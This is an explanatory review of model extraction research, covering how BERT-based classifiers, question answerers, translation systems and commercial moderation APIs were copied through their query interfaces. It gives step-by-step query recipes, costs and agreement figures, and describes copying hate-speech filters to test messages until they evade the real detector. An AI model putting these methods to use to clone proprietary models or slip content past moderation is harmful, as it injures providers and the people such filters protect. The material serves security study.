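# Copying BERT-based classifiers, question answerers and machine translation systems through their APIs: what was shown, and why restricted outputs helped

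## What does it mean to copy a language model through its API?

Model extraction means copying a machine learning model without access to its parameters, the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Many companies keep these parameters on their own servers and let outsiders use their language models only through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns an answer. An attacker can send the API a large number of inputs, save the answers, and train a second model to give the same ones. The model behind the API is called the victim, and the attacker's model is called the copy.

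Between 2019 and 2023, researchers copied text classifiers, models that find answers in a passage, and commercial machine translation systems, often cheaply. All of these models have a restricted range of outputs: a classifier returns one of a few labels, a question answerer returns part of the passage, and a translation system returns a translation that the input largely determines. It is less clear how much these restrictions contributed to the attackers' success, and how much of that success carries over to models that write free text.

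### The attack loop

In the simplest form of the attack, the attacker collects inputs, such as sentences from Wikipedia, sends each one to the victim model, and trains the copy on the inputs and the victim's answers as if a human had labelled them. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) did this in a single pass in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*. Providers usually charge per query and often cap the rate, so the attacker's main expense is the number of inputs sent, called the query budget.

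An attacker can reduce the number of queries needed by using the partly trained copy to choose the next inputs. In *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019) query the victim on a random batch from a large public pool of text and train a first copy on the answers. They then run the copy on the whole pool and select, for instance, the sentences on which its predictions are least certain. They query the victim on those sentences, retrain the copy, and repeat until the query budget runs out. Selecting the sentences uses no queries, because the attacker runs the copy on their own machine.

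The threat model assumes that the attacker at first knows what kind of input the API accepts and which answers it can give, but not the model's architecture, parameters or training data. In their main experiments, however, Pal and colleagues gave the victim and the copy the same architecture, reasoning that an attacker can find out the architecture first through other attacks.

APIs also differ in how much each answer reveals. Some return a probability for every possible label, such as 98% positive and 2% negative. Others return only a hard label, such as "positive". Pal and colleagues measured the difference on image classifiers with a budget of 10,000 queries. On a set of small colour photographs, the copy matched the victim's answer 64% of the time when trained on hard labels and 77% when trained on probabilities. On German traffic signs, the figures were 73% and 87%. They attribute the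 gap to the full set of probabilities, which gives the copy information about every label from each query.

### Why an attacker would want a copy

The obvious motive for copying a model is money. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) noted in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that Google then set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries for models that users offered to one another. Someone with a copy can avoid such fees. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) point out in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* that an attacker could also launch a competing service without investing in data and engineering, which can cost millions of dollars.

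Other attackers want to practice on the copy. If the victim filters spam or malware, they can privately test messages against the copy until one gets through, then send that one to the real filter. A copy may also make it easier to work out what was in the victim's training data, since many privacy attacks work better when the attacker has the model's parameters.

These motives require different kinds of copy. Someone building a rival translation service needs a copy that translates well, preferably without the victim's mistakes, while someone trying to get past a filter needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the filter.

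### What extraction is not

The training step is the same as in distillation, the standard technique of training one model (usually a smaller one) to reproduce the outputs of another. A company that distils its own model has permission to do so, and normally has the original training data and the full output probabilities. As Wallace and colleagues observe, an attacker typically has neither the data nor the probabilities, and so sends the victim model inputs that differ from its training data.

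Copying a model through its API is different from stealing its weight file. A thief who takes the file has the exact model, but has to break into the company's systems or find an insider. Copying through the API requires only an account, and it produces a model with different parameters that gives similar answers.

The word "extraction" causes some confusion because it can mean more than copying. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses it for attempts to make a model recite memorised training examples, to recover its parameters or architecture, and to reconstruct its hidden prompts. Copying here means what the survey calls functionality extraction, without the recovery of parameters.

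### BERT and fine-tuning

Most of the text classifiers and question answerers in these experiments started from BERT, a model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google (*BERT*, 2018). BERT is an encoder, meaning it turns each word of an input into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the words around it. Its two main versions have 110 million and 340 million parameters. To train it, Devlin and colleagues took about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, picked out 15% of the word pieces, hid most of those, and had the model predict the originals from the context on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence really followed another. This stage is called pretraining and needs no human labels. Google then released the pretrained model for anyone to download.

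To make a sentiment classifier out of BERT, a developer adds a small task layer on top. This layer takes one vector that represents the whole input and computes a score for each label. In the large version of BERT, every vector has 1,024 numbers, so a layer for two labels has 2,048 weights, while the encoder has 340 million. The layer for question answering is about as small. It has one vector for the start of the answer and one for the end, and the model compares each word of the passage with both to find the stretch of text most likely to be the answer.

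The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training the encoder and task layer together on labelled examples of the task. This takes little computing. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any result in their paper in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a processor that Google rents out. Almost all of a BERT-based victim therefore starts as a public file, and the attacker can start from the same file. Krishna and colleagues suspected from the outset that this makes copying easier.

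### What the APIs return

Krishna and colleagues attacked BERT models for four tasks: sentiment classification, natural language inference, yes/no question answering and extractive question answering. In natural language inference, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The usual training data is MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 examples from ten genres of speech and writing (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*). The yes/no questions come from *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia passages. In extractive question answering, the format of *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the answer must be a stretch of words copied from the passage.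 Wallace and colleagues added translation, where the API returns text without probabilities.

| Task | Example input | Answer | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | "The hamlet was established in Light" | positive (99.99%) | 2 |
| Natural language inference | "Hanna Huyskova won the gold medal for Belarus in freestyle skiing"; "Belarus is a country" | entailment | 3 |
| Yes/no question | A passage saying that the San Jose Sharks reached the Stanley Cup finals once and lost; "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?" | no | 2 |
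| Extractive question answering | A passage about rain; "What causes precipitation to fall?" | "gravity" | any stretch of the passage |
| English–German translation | "Save me it's over 100°F" | "Rette mich, es ist über 100°F" | any text |

The sentiment answer is what Krishna and colleagues' victim model actually returned for a Wikipedia sentence in which they had replaced a word. It shows that a classifier has to pick a label even when the input expresses little or no sentiment.

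The first four rows are restricted outputs, meaning the answer comes from a short fixed list or from the input itself. A passage of 100 words contains 5,050 different stretches of consecutive words, but an attacker could still list them all. A translation is better described as a predictable output. The system could return any string, but very few would be correct translations of the source sentence. Open-ended generation, such as writing an essay or giving advice, lacks that constraint because many quite different answers would be acceptable.

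### How to score a copy

Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a model gives the correct answer. Agreement, which some authors call fidelity, is the share on which the copy gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong. Suppose the victim and the copy each correctly classify 90% of a set of film reviews as positive or negative. Their agreement is 100% if they misclassify the same reviews, but 80% if they misclassify entirely different ones. The rival translation service cares about accuracy, while the spammer cares about agreement.

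Krishna and colleagues compute accuracy and agreement from the top label alone, so a victim that assigns "positive" a probability of 51% and a copy that assigns it 99% count as agreeing. Accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. *BoolQ* has more yeses than noes, and a model that always answers "yes" scores 62%. In MultiNLI the three labels are equally common, according to *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), so random guessing scores about a third.

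Answer spans need a score that gives partial credit. Rajpurkar and colleagues use two measures, and both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match counts the answers that are identical to a reference answer. F1 measures the overlap in words. Take a pair they mention from their human annotators, and let "monsoon trough" be the model's answer and "movement of the monsoon trough" the reference:

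- Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference: 2 out of 2, or 1.
- Recall is the share of the reference's words that the model found: 2 out of 4, or 0.5.
- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67.

This answer scores zero on exact match, though few readers would call it wrong. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared people's answers with each other and found scores of 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1, so a perfect score is unrealistic. Either metric measures agreement with the victim when the victim's answer replaces the reference answer.

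The standard score for translation is BLEU, introduced in *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2001). It measures the share of a translation's single words that also occur in a human reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. A repeated word counts only as many times as it appears in a reference, so "the the the the the the the" scores 2/7 on single words against "The cat is on the mat". BLEU is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty of e^(1 − r/c) if the translation's total length of c words is shorter than the reference's r words.

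Papineni and colleagues put BLEU scores on a scale from 0 to 1, which later papers multiply by 100. Even good translations can score low, because good translators choose different words. On the 100-point scale, a human translator in their test got 25.7 against two reference translations and 34.7 against four. BLEU is therefore useful for comparing two systems on the same test set, but a score means almost nothing as a percentage. Wallace and colleagues measure agreement with inter-system BLEU, which compares the copy's translations with the victim's.

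### Before BERT

The idea is older than large language models. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published a method for copying binary linear classifiers using only their hard labels, the class assigned to each input. These classifiers sort inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that copying a model is much easier when the API returns probabilities. A logistic regression model with d input features has d + 1 unknown parameters, and each probability it returns gives one linear equation in them, so d + 1 well-chosen queries reveal the whole model. Their test models took 41 queries on average. They also tested commercial services, using models they had uploaded themselves. Getting an exact equivalent of a digit classifier on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds. When the API returned only the predicted label, they needed up to 100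 times as many queries.

Nobody can solve for the parameters of a deep network in this way, so attackers trained imitations instead. Pal and colleagues describe how this approach developed with image classifiers. In 2017 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues trained rough copies on a little data resembling the victim's own, then used them to craft images that would fool the victim. The next year Jacson Correia-Silva and colleagues copied image networks by mixing unrelated pictures into the training data.

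Pal and colleagues then applied the method to text. They queried small convolutional networks, each with a single layer of filters over word vectors, using Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the task. With 30,000 queries and hard labels, the best copies agreed with the victim on 83% to 84% of film reviews, 87% of news items and 72% of questions sorted into six types. Even with 100,000 queries made of random words, agreement was only 53% on one of the two film review sets, 36% on news and 22% on questions. In their experiments on image classifiers, noise had failed because the victim gave nearly all of it the same few labels (one network labelled most of its noise "frog"), so the copy learned almost nothing about the others. Later that year, Krishna and colleagues' experiments with random words on BERT cast doubt on the apparent need for real sentences.

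## How well were sentiment and other text classifiers copied?

Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned three classifiers from BERT-large, the bigger of BERT's two main versions, and then attacked them. The first, trained on a standard sentiment dataset called SST-2, sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. The other two labelled MultiNLI's inference pairs and answered BoolQ's yes/no questions. The copies also started from BERT-large. The attack used none of the original classifiers' training data, and in the main experiments the researchers sent each classifier as many queries as it had training examples.

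### Random words and altered Wikipedia sentences

Krishna and colleagues' crudest queries were random strings of the 10,000 most common words in WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles, each about as long as an ordinary sentence. They also tried real sentences from the same collection, replacing any word outside the top 10,000 with a random one from the list. The victim model often classified nonsense with high confidence. For example, it rated "circumstances meet via novel. tries 1963, Society" as positive with a probability of 99.45%.

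For BoolQ, they paired a Wikipedia paragraph with a fake question made of a starter such as "is" or "does" followed by 5 to 15 words drawn at random from the paragraph.

The table shows the accuracy of each model, with the copy's agreement with the victim in brackets.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 sentiment | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% (92.8%) | 91.4% (94.9%) |
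| MultiNLI inference | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% (80.4%) | 77.8% (82.2%) |
| BoolQ yes/no | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% (72.5%) |
| BoolQ, 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | – | 72.7% (84.7%) |

The sentiment copies were nearly as accurate as the victim model. On the test set of only 872 sentences, the copy trained on Wikipedia text got about 15 fewer right than the victim. On MultiNLI the gap was eight percentage points.

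The copy's 66.8% score in the smaller BoolQ attack overstates its success, because always answering "yes" scores 62%. The victim beat that baseline by 14 points and the copy by fewer than five. With 50 times as many queries, the copy's margin rose to more than ten points. When the queries were random words, training never converged. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the victim may have been wrong too often for the copy to learn much from it, or that yes/no answers carry too little information about such a complex task. If the second explanation is right, a small set of outputs can also make copying harder.

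### Building queries for the inference task

An inference query needs two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the copy's accuracy depended heavily on how similar they were. Krishna and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences as premises and compared several ways of making the hypothesis:

| Hypothesis | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| An unrelated Wikipedia sentence | 52.0% |
| The premise with its words shuffled | 56.1% |
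| The premise with one word replaced | 72.8% |
| The premise with two words replaced | 74.6% |
| The premise with three words replaced | 76.0% |
| The premise with four words replaced | 76.5% |
| Three words replaced, and rare words swapped for common ones | 77.8% |

When the premise and hypothesis had few words in common, the victim almost always predicted "neutral" or "contradiction", so the copy's training data contained hardly any examples of entailment. When the hypothesis was a shuffled premise, the victim usually predicted "entailment", and the copy learned little about the other two labels. Replacing a few words of the premise produced a more balanced mix of labels. One premise was "He and David Lewis lived together as a couple from around 1930 to 25th". The hypothesis replaced "and David Lewis" with "92 Shakespeare's See", and the victim labelled the pair a contradiction with a probability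 of 99.78%.

R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues had found in the same year that inference models rely on word overlap as a shortcut. An attacker could exploit this by varying the overlap to get a balanced set of labels from the victim model, without understanding the task or writing sensible sentence pairs. The attacker could also tell from the answers alone, without labelled test data, whether the labels were unbalanced.

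Vocabulary mattered about as much as grammar. A copy trained on random words from MultiNLI's own vocabulary, with three of them replaced in the hypothesis, reached 78.1% accuracy, slightly better than the best copy trained on real Wikipedia sentences. An outsider would not have MultiNLI's word list, but could probably approximate it from similar public text.

### How many queries the copies needed

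Krishna and colleagues then varied the query budget from a tenth of the victim's training set to ten times its size. These are the copies' accuracies:

| Task and queries | 0.1× | 0.2× | 1× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, random words | 75.9% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| SST-2, Wikipedia | 89.6% | 90.6% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| MultiNLI, random words | 59.1% | 70.6% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| MultiNLI, Wikipedia | 68.0% | 71.6% | 77.8% | 79.3% |
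| BoolQ, Wikipedia | 62.1% | 63.1% | 66.8% | 70.3% |

On SST-2, about 6,700 Wikipedia sentences labelled by the victim model were enough to train a copy to 89.6% accuracy. A model that Krishna and colleagues trained on the same number of real, human-labelled examples scored 90.4%, so the victim's labels for Wikipedia sentences were nearly as useful as human labels for film reviews. Queries beyond the 1× budget barely improved accuracy.

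The attacker does much worse in the same comparison on MultiNLI. A copy trained on nearly four million queries reached 79.3% accuracy, while a model trained on only 39,000 genuine labelled pairs reached 81.9%. Sentences with three swapped words probably cover too little of the range of real inference questions, and sending more of them does not fix that.

The cost estimates use Google's 2019 prices, roughly a dollar per thousand queries, so the small SST-2 attack would have cost about $6. Google sold sentiment analysis but had no API for inference or yes/no questions, so Krishna and colleagues extrapolated those costs from its prices for other language tasks. They argue this is reasonable because all their victim models are BERT-large plus one layer and need similar computing power. They also warn against taking the exact sums seriously, because an attacker might spread the queries over several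 free accounts or scrape answers from a public web page that uses the model.

### Hard labels were almost as good

In these experiments the victim returned a probability for each label. Krishna and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia attacks at the 1× budget with the victim returning only the predicted label. The copy's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3% on SST-2 (a difference of one sentence), from 77.8% to 77.1% on MultiNLI, and from 66.8% to 66.0% on BoolQ. Its agreement with the victim dropped by about one point on SST-2 and MultiNLI and rose by half a point on BoolQ.

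This seems hard to reconcile with the results for two of the image classifiers of Pal and colleagues, where hard labels lowered the copy's agreement with the original by 13 or 14 points. For a third, which read handwritten digits and was much easier to copy, the drop was under three points. *Caliber* (2026), a proposal for protecting APIs that return scores, likewise says that training on full scores takes far fewer examples than training on hard labels.

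These results are compatible if the benefit of probabilities depends on the difficulty of the task, the number of labels and the number of queries. With two labels, a probability adds only the victim's degree of confidence, which may help the copy little after tens of thousands of answers. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) provides some support for this. Copies trained on hard labels instead of probabilities were 0.4 to 0.7 points less accurate on three datasets, but 2.6 points less accurate on a fourth, which had the most labels (ten) and the fewest queries (about 7,100). Because the fourth dataset differed in both respects, the experiment cannot show which was responsible for the larger drop.

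### Queries from the wrong domain

An attacker who wants to copy a classifier of restaurant reviews might not have restaurant reviews, but can easily find other reviews or news articles. He and colleagues tested how much this matters. They fine-tuned BERT victims on four datasets:

- **TP-US:** American reviews from the website Trustpilot, labelled by sentiment, with 22,142 training examples.
- **Yelp:** reviews labelled positive or negative, with 520,000 training examples.
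- **AG:** news items in four topics, with 112,000 training examples.
- **Blog:** blog posts in ten topics, with 7,098 training examples.

They queried each victim with Amazon product reviews or with news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Query budgets are again multiples of the size of the victim's training set, and scores are accuracies in per cent.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Reviews: 0.1× / 1× / 5× | News: 0.1× / 1× / 5× |
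|---|---|---|---|
| TP-US | 85.5 | 80.0 / 85.3 / 85.8 | 79.2 / 84.2 / 85.5 |
| Yelp | 95.6 | 92.4 / 94.1 / 95.0 | 88.2 / 91.1 / 93.1 |
| AG | 94.5 | 86.6 / 88.6 / 91.3 | 89.1 / 90.5 / 92.3 |
| Blog | 97.1 | 36.8 / 88.2 / 92.8 | 18.0 / 83.1 / 87.6 |

Reviews were better for copying the review classifiers, and news articles were better for copying the news classifier, but the difference was at most about four points. News articles were still good enough to copy a Trustpilot classifier almost perfectly.

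The exception was Blog, where the smallest budget gave the attacker about 710 answers to learn ten topics from, and the copy trained on news scored 18%. With a budget half the size of the training set, the copy trained on reviews reached 84.6%, but the one trained on news reached only 32.9%. He et al. attributed the poor results at the smallest budget to the small number of examples. The large gap between reviews and news suggests that the choice of text also matters when examples are scarce, perhaps because news articles cover only some of the blog topics.

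He and colleagues also queried the victims with their own training texts, without the human labels. The resulting copies scored from 0.3 points below their victims to 1.0 point above them. The victims' answers were therefore about as good for training as the original labels, so most of the loss in the other attacks must come from the choice of queries. At Google's prices, the 1× attacks would have cost from $7.10 for Blog to $520 for Yelp, and IBM charged three times as much.

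### Choosing which sentences to send

If the choice of queries accounts for most of the loss, an attacker should be able to do better by choosing them carefully. Pal and colleagues had already proposed using the partly trained copy to pick the next batch, and *ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), the published version of that work, compares ways of doing so. One is to pick the sentences with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the copy assigns to each label. With two labels, entropy is highest when the copy gives each a probability of one half. The other, called K-center, adds variety by repeatedly picking the sentence whose predicted probabilities are furthest from those of the closest sentence already in the set.

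The victims were again small networks from before BERT, and the copies had no pretraining. With 30,000 Wikipedia sentences and hard labels, choosing sentences by K-center rather than at random raised the copies' agreement with the victims from 82.4% to 84.0% on MR, a set of short film reviews, and from 79.2% to 82.9% on IMDB, a set of longer ones. On AG News, choosing the sentences with the most uncertain predictions raised agreement from 84.2% to 87.0%. Sending the whole pool of 89,000 sentences gave 86.2% on MR, 86.4% on IMDB and 90.1% on AG News.

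Careful selection therefore closed roughly half the gap between 30,000 random sentences and the full pool. The size of the benefit is uncertain, though, because the scores are noisy. On IMDB, agreement with random selection fell from 78.8% to 74.7% when the budget rose from 15,000 to 20,000 queries, a larger change than most of the gains from careful selection.

Pal and colleagues also used the full pool to copy convolutional networks with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, and vice versa. Agreement ranged from 84.8% to 92.6%, compared with 86.2% to 93.0% when the architectures matched.

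Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *MeaeQ*, used far fewer queries, from 120 to 960 in their main comparison. They noticed that random Wikipedia sentences can be useless for some tasks. When they sent such sentences to a hate speech detector, the answers were split as unevenly as 30 to 1, because Wikipedia contains very little hate speech.

Their remedy has two steps, and the attacker performs both before sending anything to the victim:

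1. **Filter for relevance.** The attacker takes a public inference model trained on MultiNLI and uses each Wikipedia sentence as the premise. The hypothesis is a fixed description of the task, such as "This is a movie review." Only sentences with an entailment probability of at least 95% stay in the pool.
2. **Remove near-duplicates.** The attacker turns the remaining sentences into vectors, groups them into as many clusters as there are queries in the budget, and sends the sentence closest to the centre of each cluster.

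Dai and colleagues tested this method on BERT-base victims that returned only the predicted label, without probabilities. They compared it with random sampling, as used in Krishna and colleagues' attack, and with Pal and colleagues' uncertainty method. The table gives average agreement over ten runs.

| Victim | Queries | Random | Most uncertain | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2% | 53.2% | 75.8% |
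| Hate speech | 574 | 47.7% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| SST-2 | 201 | 67.8% | 74.1% | 82.5% |
| SST-2 | 536 | 78.6% | 82.8% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 120 | 53.4% | 56.3% | 65.3% |
| IMDB | 320 | 63.2% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
| AG News | 360 | 75.9% | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| AG News | 960 | 82.3% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

The biggest improvement was on hate speech. With 191 random sentences, the copy's accuracy was 50.0% in all ten runs, which suggests that it gave every post the same label. The improvement was smallest on AG News, where Dai and colleagues point out that many Wikipedia sentences read like news. Random sampling over several rounds reached 81.1% on that dataset with 360 queries, less than a point behind MeaeQ.

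On SST-2, the copy made with 536 queries was 84.8% accurate, compared with 92.6% for its victim. At the 2019 rate, those queries would have cost about 50 cents. The method's advantage shrinks as the budget grows, partly because the clustering step has less effect when the attacker can send most of the filtered sentences.

Real data from the task still worked better than filtered sentences. With 320 queries drawn from IMDB's training reviews, the copy agreed with the original classifier 84.7% of the time, compared with 79.9% for filtered Wikipedia sentences and 63.2% for random ones.

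Dai and colleagues also attacked ChatGPT (the gpt-3.5-turbo model), a general-purpose chatbot. They told it to act as a hate speech detector and reply only "Hate" or "Nohate", then sent it about 1,530 sentences. Their best copy, a large version of RoBERTa (a successor to BERT), agreed with ChatGPT on 85.4% of the test posts and had an accuracy of 79.5%, against ChatGPT's 83.3%. These are the best of ten attempts, so a typical attack would do somewhat worse. Still, they copied this one narrow behaviour of ChatGPT with a model that was probably a tiny fraction of its size.

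### Copies of commercial moderation services

The researchers had trained most of these victim models themselves. But Shen and colleagues (2025), in *HateBench*, copied two that companies offered to the public: Google's Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity, and OpenAI's Moderation API. They also copied TweetHate, an open-source detector. They wanted to test hateful messages on each copy before sending them to the real filter.

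The queries came from a set of 7,838 texts that language models had written about various identity groups. Copies based on BERT agreed with the three detectors on 93.3% to 95.0% of test texts, and copies based on RoBERTa on 93.6% to 95.5%. The RoBERTa copy of Perspective was 84.1% accurate, compared with 82.1% for Perspective itself. But the queries and the test texts came from the same dataset, which makes the attack easier than one using Wikipedia sentences. Agreement on ordinary social media posts could be lower.

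Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, rebuilding the dataset with nine language models, three of them new to the benchmark. They confirmed the original study's overall findings about evading the detectors, but think that bias in the datasets led it to overestimate its results slightly.

Models that reach 95% agreement can also differ from one another. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, extracted copies of sentiment, medical image and census data classifiers, then made thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off a small share of its units. Variants with similar overall agreement could give conflicting answers on the same input. When predicting who earns more than $50,000, some variants disagreed with the copy they were made from on 8% to 10% of people.

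## How was a question answering model copied with meaningless questions?

Krishna and colleagues trained a copy of a question answering model on meaningless questions, and the copy scored 95% as high as the original on real ones. One might expect such a model to be harder to copy than a sentiment classifier, which chooses between two labels, because a model that looks for answers in a 100-word passage has about 5,000 stretches of text to choose from.

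Their victim was BERT-large, fine-tuned on the 87,599 training questions of SQuAD 1.1. To build the dataset, Rajpurkar and colleagues took paragraphs from 536 prominent Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers. They asked the workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting to enforce this. At the recommended four minutes per paragraph and $9 an hour, wages for the full set of 23,215 paragraphs would come to about $14,000. The attacker replaces this work with a simple procedure.

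### Making the queries

For each query, Krishna and colleagues did the following:

1. Take a passage. This is either a real paragraph from WikiText-103 or a string of random words as long as one. Common words turn up in the random strings about as often as they do on Wikipedia.
2. Pick between 5 and 15 words at random from the passage and put them in a row.
3. Add a starter word at the front and a question mark at the end. The starter comes from a list of 22 words, which includes "what", "who" and "when" but also "during" and "according".

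As with the classifiers, they then sent the queries to the victim and fine-tuned another BERT-large on its answers.

One of the real passages describes the storms that hit Allied troops at Suvla in late 1915. Its first sentence mentions "the proximity of Ottoman forces". The recipe produced the question "For The proximity to the from untenable more?", and the victim answered "Ottoman forces". The question has no meaning, so nobody can say whether the answer is right. It still gives the copy a complete training example, because the passage and question are paired with "Ottoman" as the start of the answer and "forces" as the end.

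When the queries are made of random words, both the passage and the question are nonsense. One question was "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?" The victim model answered "Alumni terrestrial the of of roads Kashyap", which is seven consecutive words from the passage.

### How well the copies did

The table gives F1 scores on real SQuAD questions. A budget of 1× is 87,599 queries. The first row gives the same model's score when trained on real questions with human answers.

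| Training data | 0.1× | 0.2× | 0.5× | 1× | 2× | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 84.1 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | – | – | – |
| Wikipedia passages, nonsense questions | 72.4 | 79.6 | 83.8 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 89.4 |
| Random words, nonsense questions | 60.6 | 68.5 | 75.8 | 79.1 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 85.8 |

The victim's answers exactly matched a reference answer 83.9% of the time. At the 1× budget, the copy trained on Wikipedia passages did so 77.1% of the time, and the copy trained on random words 68.5%. Krishna and colleagues estimate that this budget costs $115, so the 10× attack would cost a little over $1,000.

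Training on 87,599 nonsense questions about real passages produced a slightly worse model than training on 17,520 real questions, so a nonsense question was worth roughly a fifth of a real one. But nonsense questions are easy to generate, and adding more kept improving the copy. With ten times as many questions, the copy trained on Wikipedia passages scored only 1.2 points below the victim model. The inference copies had gained much less from extra queries.

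Krishna and colleagues built their yes/no questions in almost the same way, but the copy trained on them did far worse than the SQuAD copy. Even at the 10× budget, it achieved little more than half of its victim's margin over always answering "yes". The SQuAD model had thousands of possible answers instead of two, so having few possible outputs cannot be what made it easy to copy. A more likely reason is that each SQuAD answer points to a place in the passage, which gives the attacker much more information than a yes or no. However, the yes/no task is also harder, which may explain part of the gap.

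Nizar and Kobren (2020), in *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks*, repeated the SQuAD attack to get a copy on which they could practise fooling the original. They used BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, for both models, sent as many queries as SQuAD has training questions, and tested on 1,000 real questions. The original scored 89.9 F1, while the copy trained on Wikipedia passages scored 83.6 and the copy trained on random words scored 75.8. Krishna and colleagues had got 83.0 with the same pair of models and Wikipedia passages, so the result does not depend on one team's code. All of these copies started from a pretrained model. A copy that Krishna and colleagues trained from scratch did far worse.

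### The question word and natural word frequencies

Krishna and colleagues also tried questions without the starter word and question mark, leaving just a handful of words from the passage. The right-hand column of the table below shows the results. In the last row, they drew the passage's words with equal probability, so a rare name was as likely to appear as "the".

| Passage | F1 with starter word and question mark | F1 without them |
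|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 86.1 | 81.7 |
| Random words, natural frequencies | 80.7 | 70.7 |
| Random words, equal frequencies | 72.6 | 52.8 |

The random passages in this comparison were as long as those in SQuAD, so the result in the middle row differs slightly from the main experiment's 79.1.

Starter words and question marks added 4 points with real passages and 20 with the most unnatural ones. Natural word frequencies added 8 points for questions with a starter word and 18 for those without. Each helped more when the other was missing, so they seem to work partly in the same way, by making the input resemble the victim model's training data. Krishna and colleagues always removed the starter word and question mark together, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the question mark.

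They also combined nonsense questions with SQuAD's passages, which an outside attacker would not normally have. That copy got 78.1% of answers exactly right, only one point more than the copy trained on other Wikipedia paragraphs. Nearly all of the gap between the Wikipedia-based copy and the victim, which scored 83.9%, therefore came from the questions.

SQuAD's passages are also from Wikipedia, so this was an easy test of whether the source of the text matters. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2020) ran a harder test on an inference model in *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots*. Their copy was 78.6% accurate when they built the queries from random words in WikiText-103's vocabulary. When they took the words from a collection of COVID-19 papers, where "RNA" and "respiratory" are common, the copy did no better than chance. Nobody seems to have run the same test on question answering,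 but an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's subject would probably do worse than the SQuAD results suggest.

### Why nonsense can teach

Copying with meaningless questions worked partly because a model can answer many SQuAD questions without understanding them. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, give the example "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage lists several buildings, each followed by its dates, so a model can find the answer by looking for a date close to the church's name.

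Weissenborn and colleagues describe this as a two-part rule that the answer should be the right type of thing and should be near words from the question. The rule accounted for 44 of the 50 correct answers they checked from a small model of their own, and for about 35 of the 55 mistakes they examined. In another experiment, they added an input marking whether each word of the passage also appeared in the question, which raised a simple network's F1 score from 58.2 to 71.8.

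A nonsense question preserves both of these clues. Its starter word suggests a type of answer, and its sampled words match particular places in the passage. Nizar and Kobren print a query about the computer game *Doom* that illustrates the second clue. When asked "By 3D the became that released the cause total lexicon, the was Doom networks?", the victim answered "multiplayer features", which appears in the passage in a sentence that also contains "became", "that", "cause" and "networks". The victim may have used both clues with one of their random passages. When asked "Where performance 04: drama. large looked?", it answered "Republic", which comes just after "drama" and "performance" in the passage and could at least be part of a place name.

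Weissenborn and colleagues studied a model from before BERT, but BERT can also answer many questions by matching words. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2019), Sugawara, Inui and colleagues replaced every word of SQuAD 1.1 with a grammatical tag and a number, such as "noun27". The same word got the same tag in the passage and the question, so the text showed which words matched but not what they meant. BERT-large trained on this text still scored 61.2 F1, compared with 91.5 on the normal version.

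In another test, they shuffled the words within each sentence but kept the answer intact. A BERT-large trained on normal text scored 62.1, and one trained on shuffled text scored 82.4. BERT clearly does more than match words, since it loses at least nine points without the original word order. This may be one reason why the copies trained on random words scored lower than those trained on real paragraphs at every budget.

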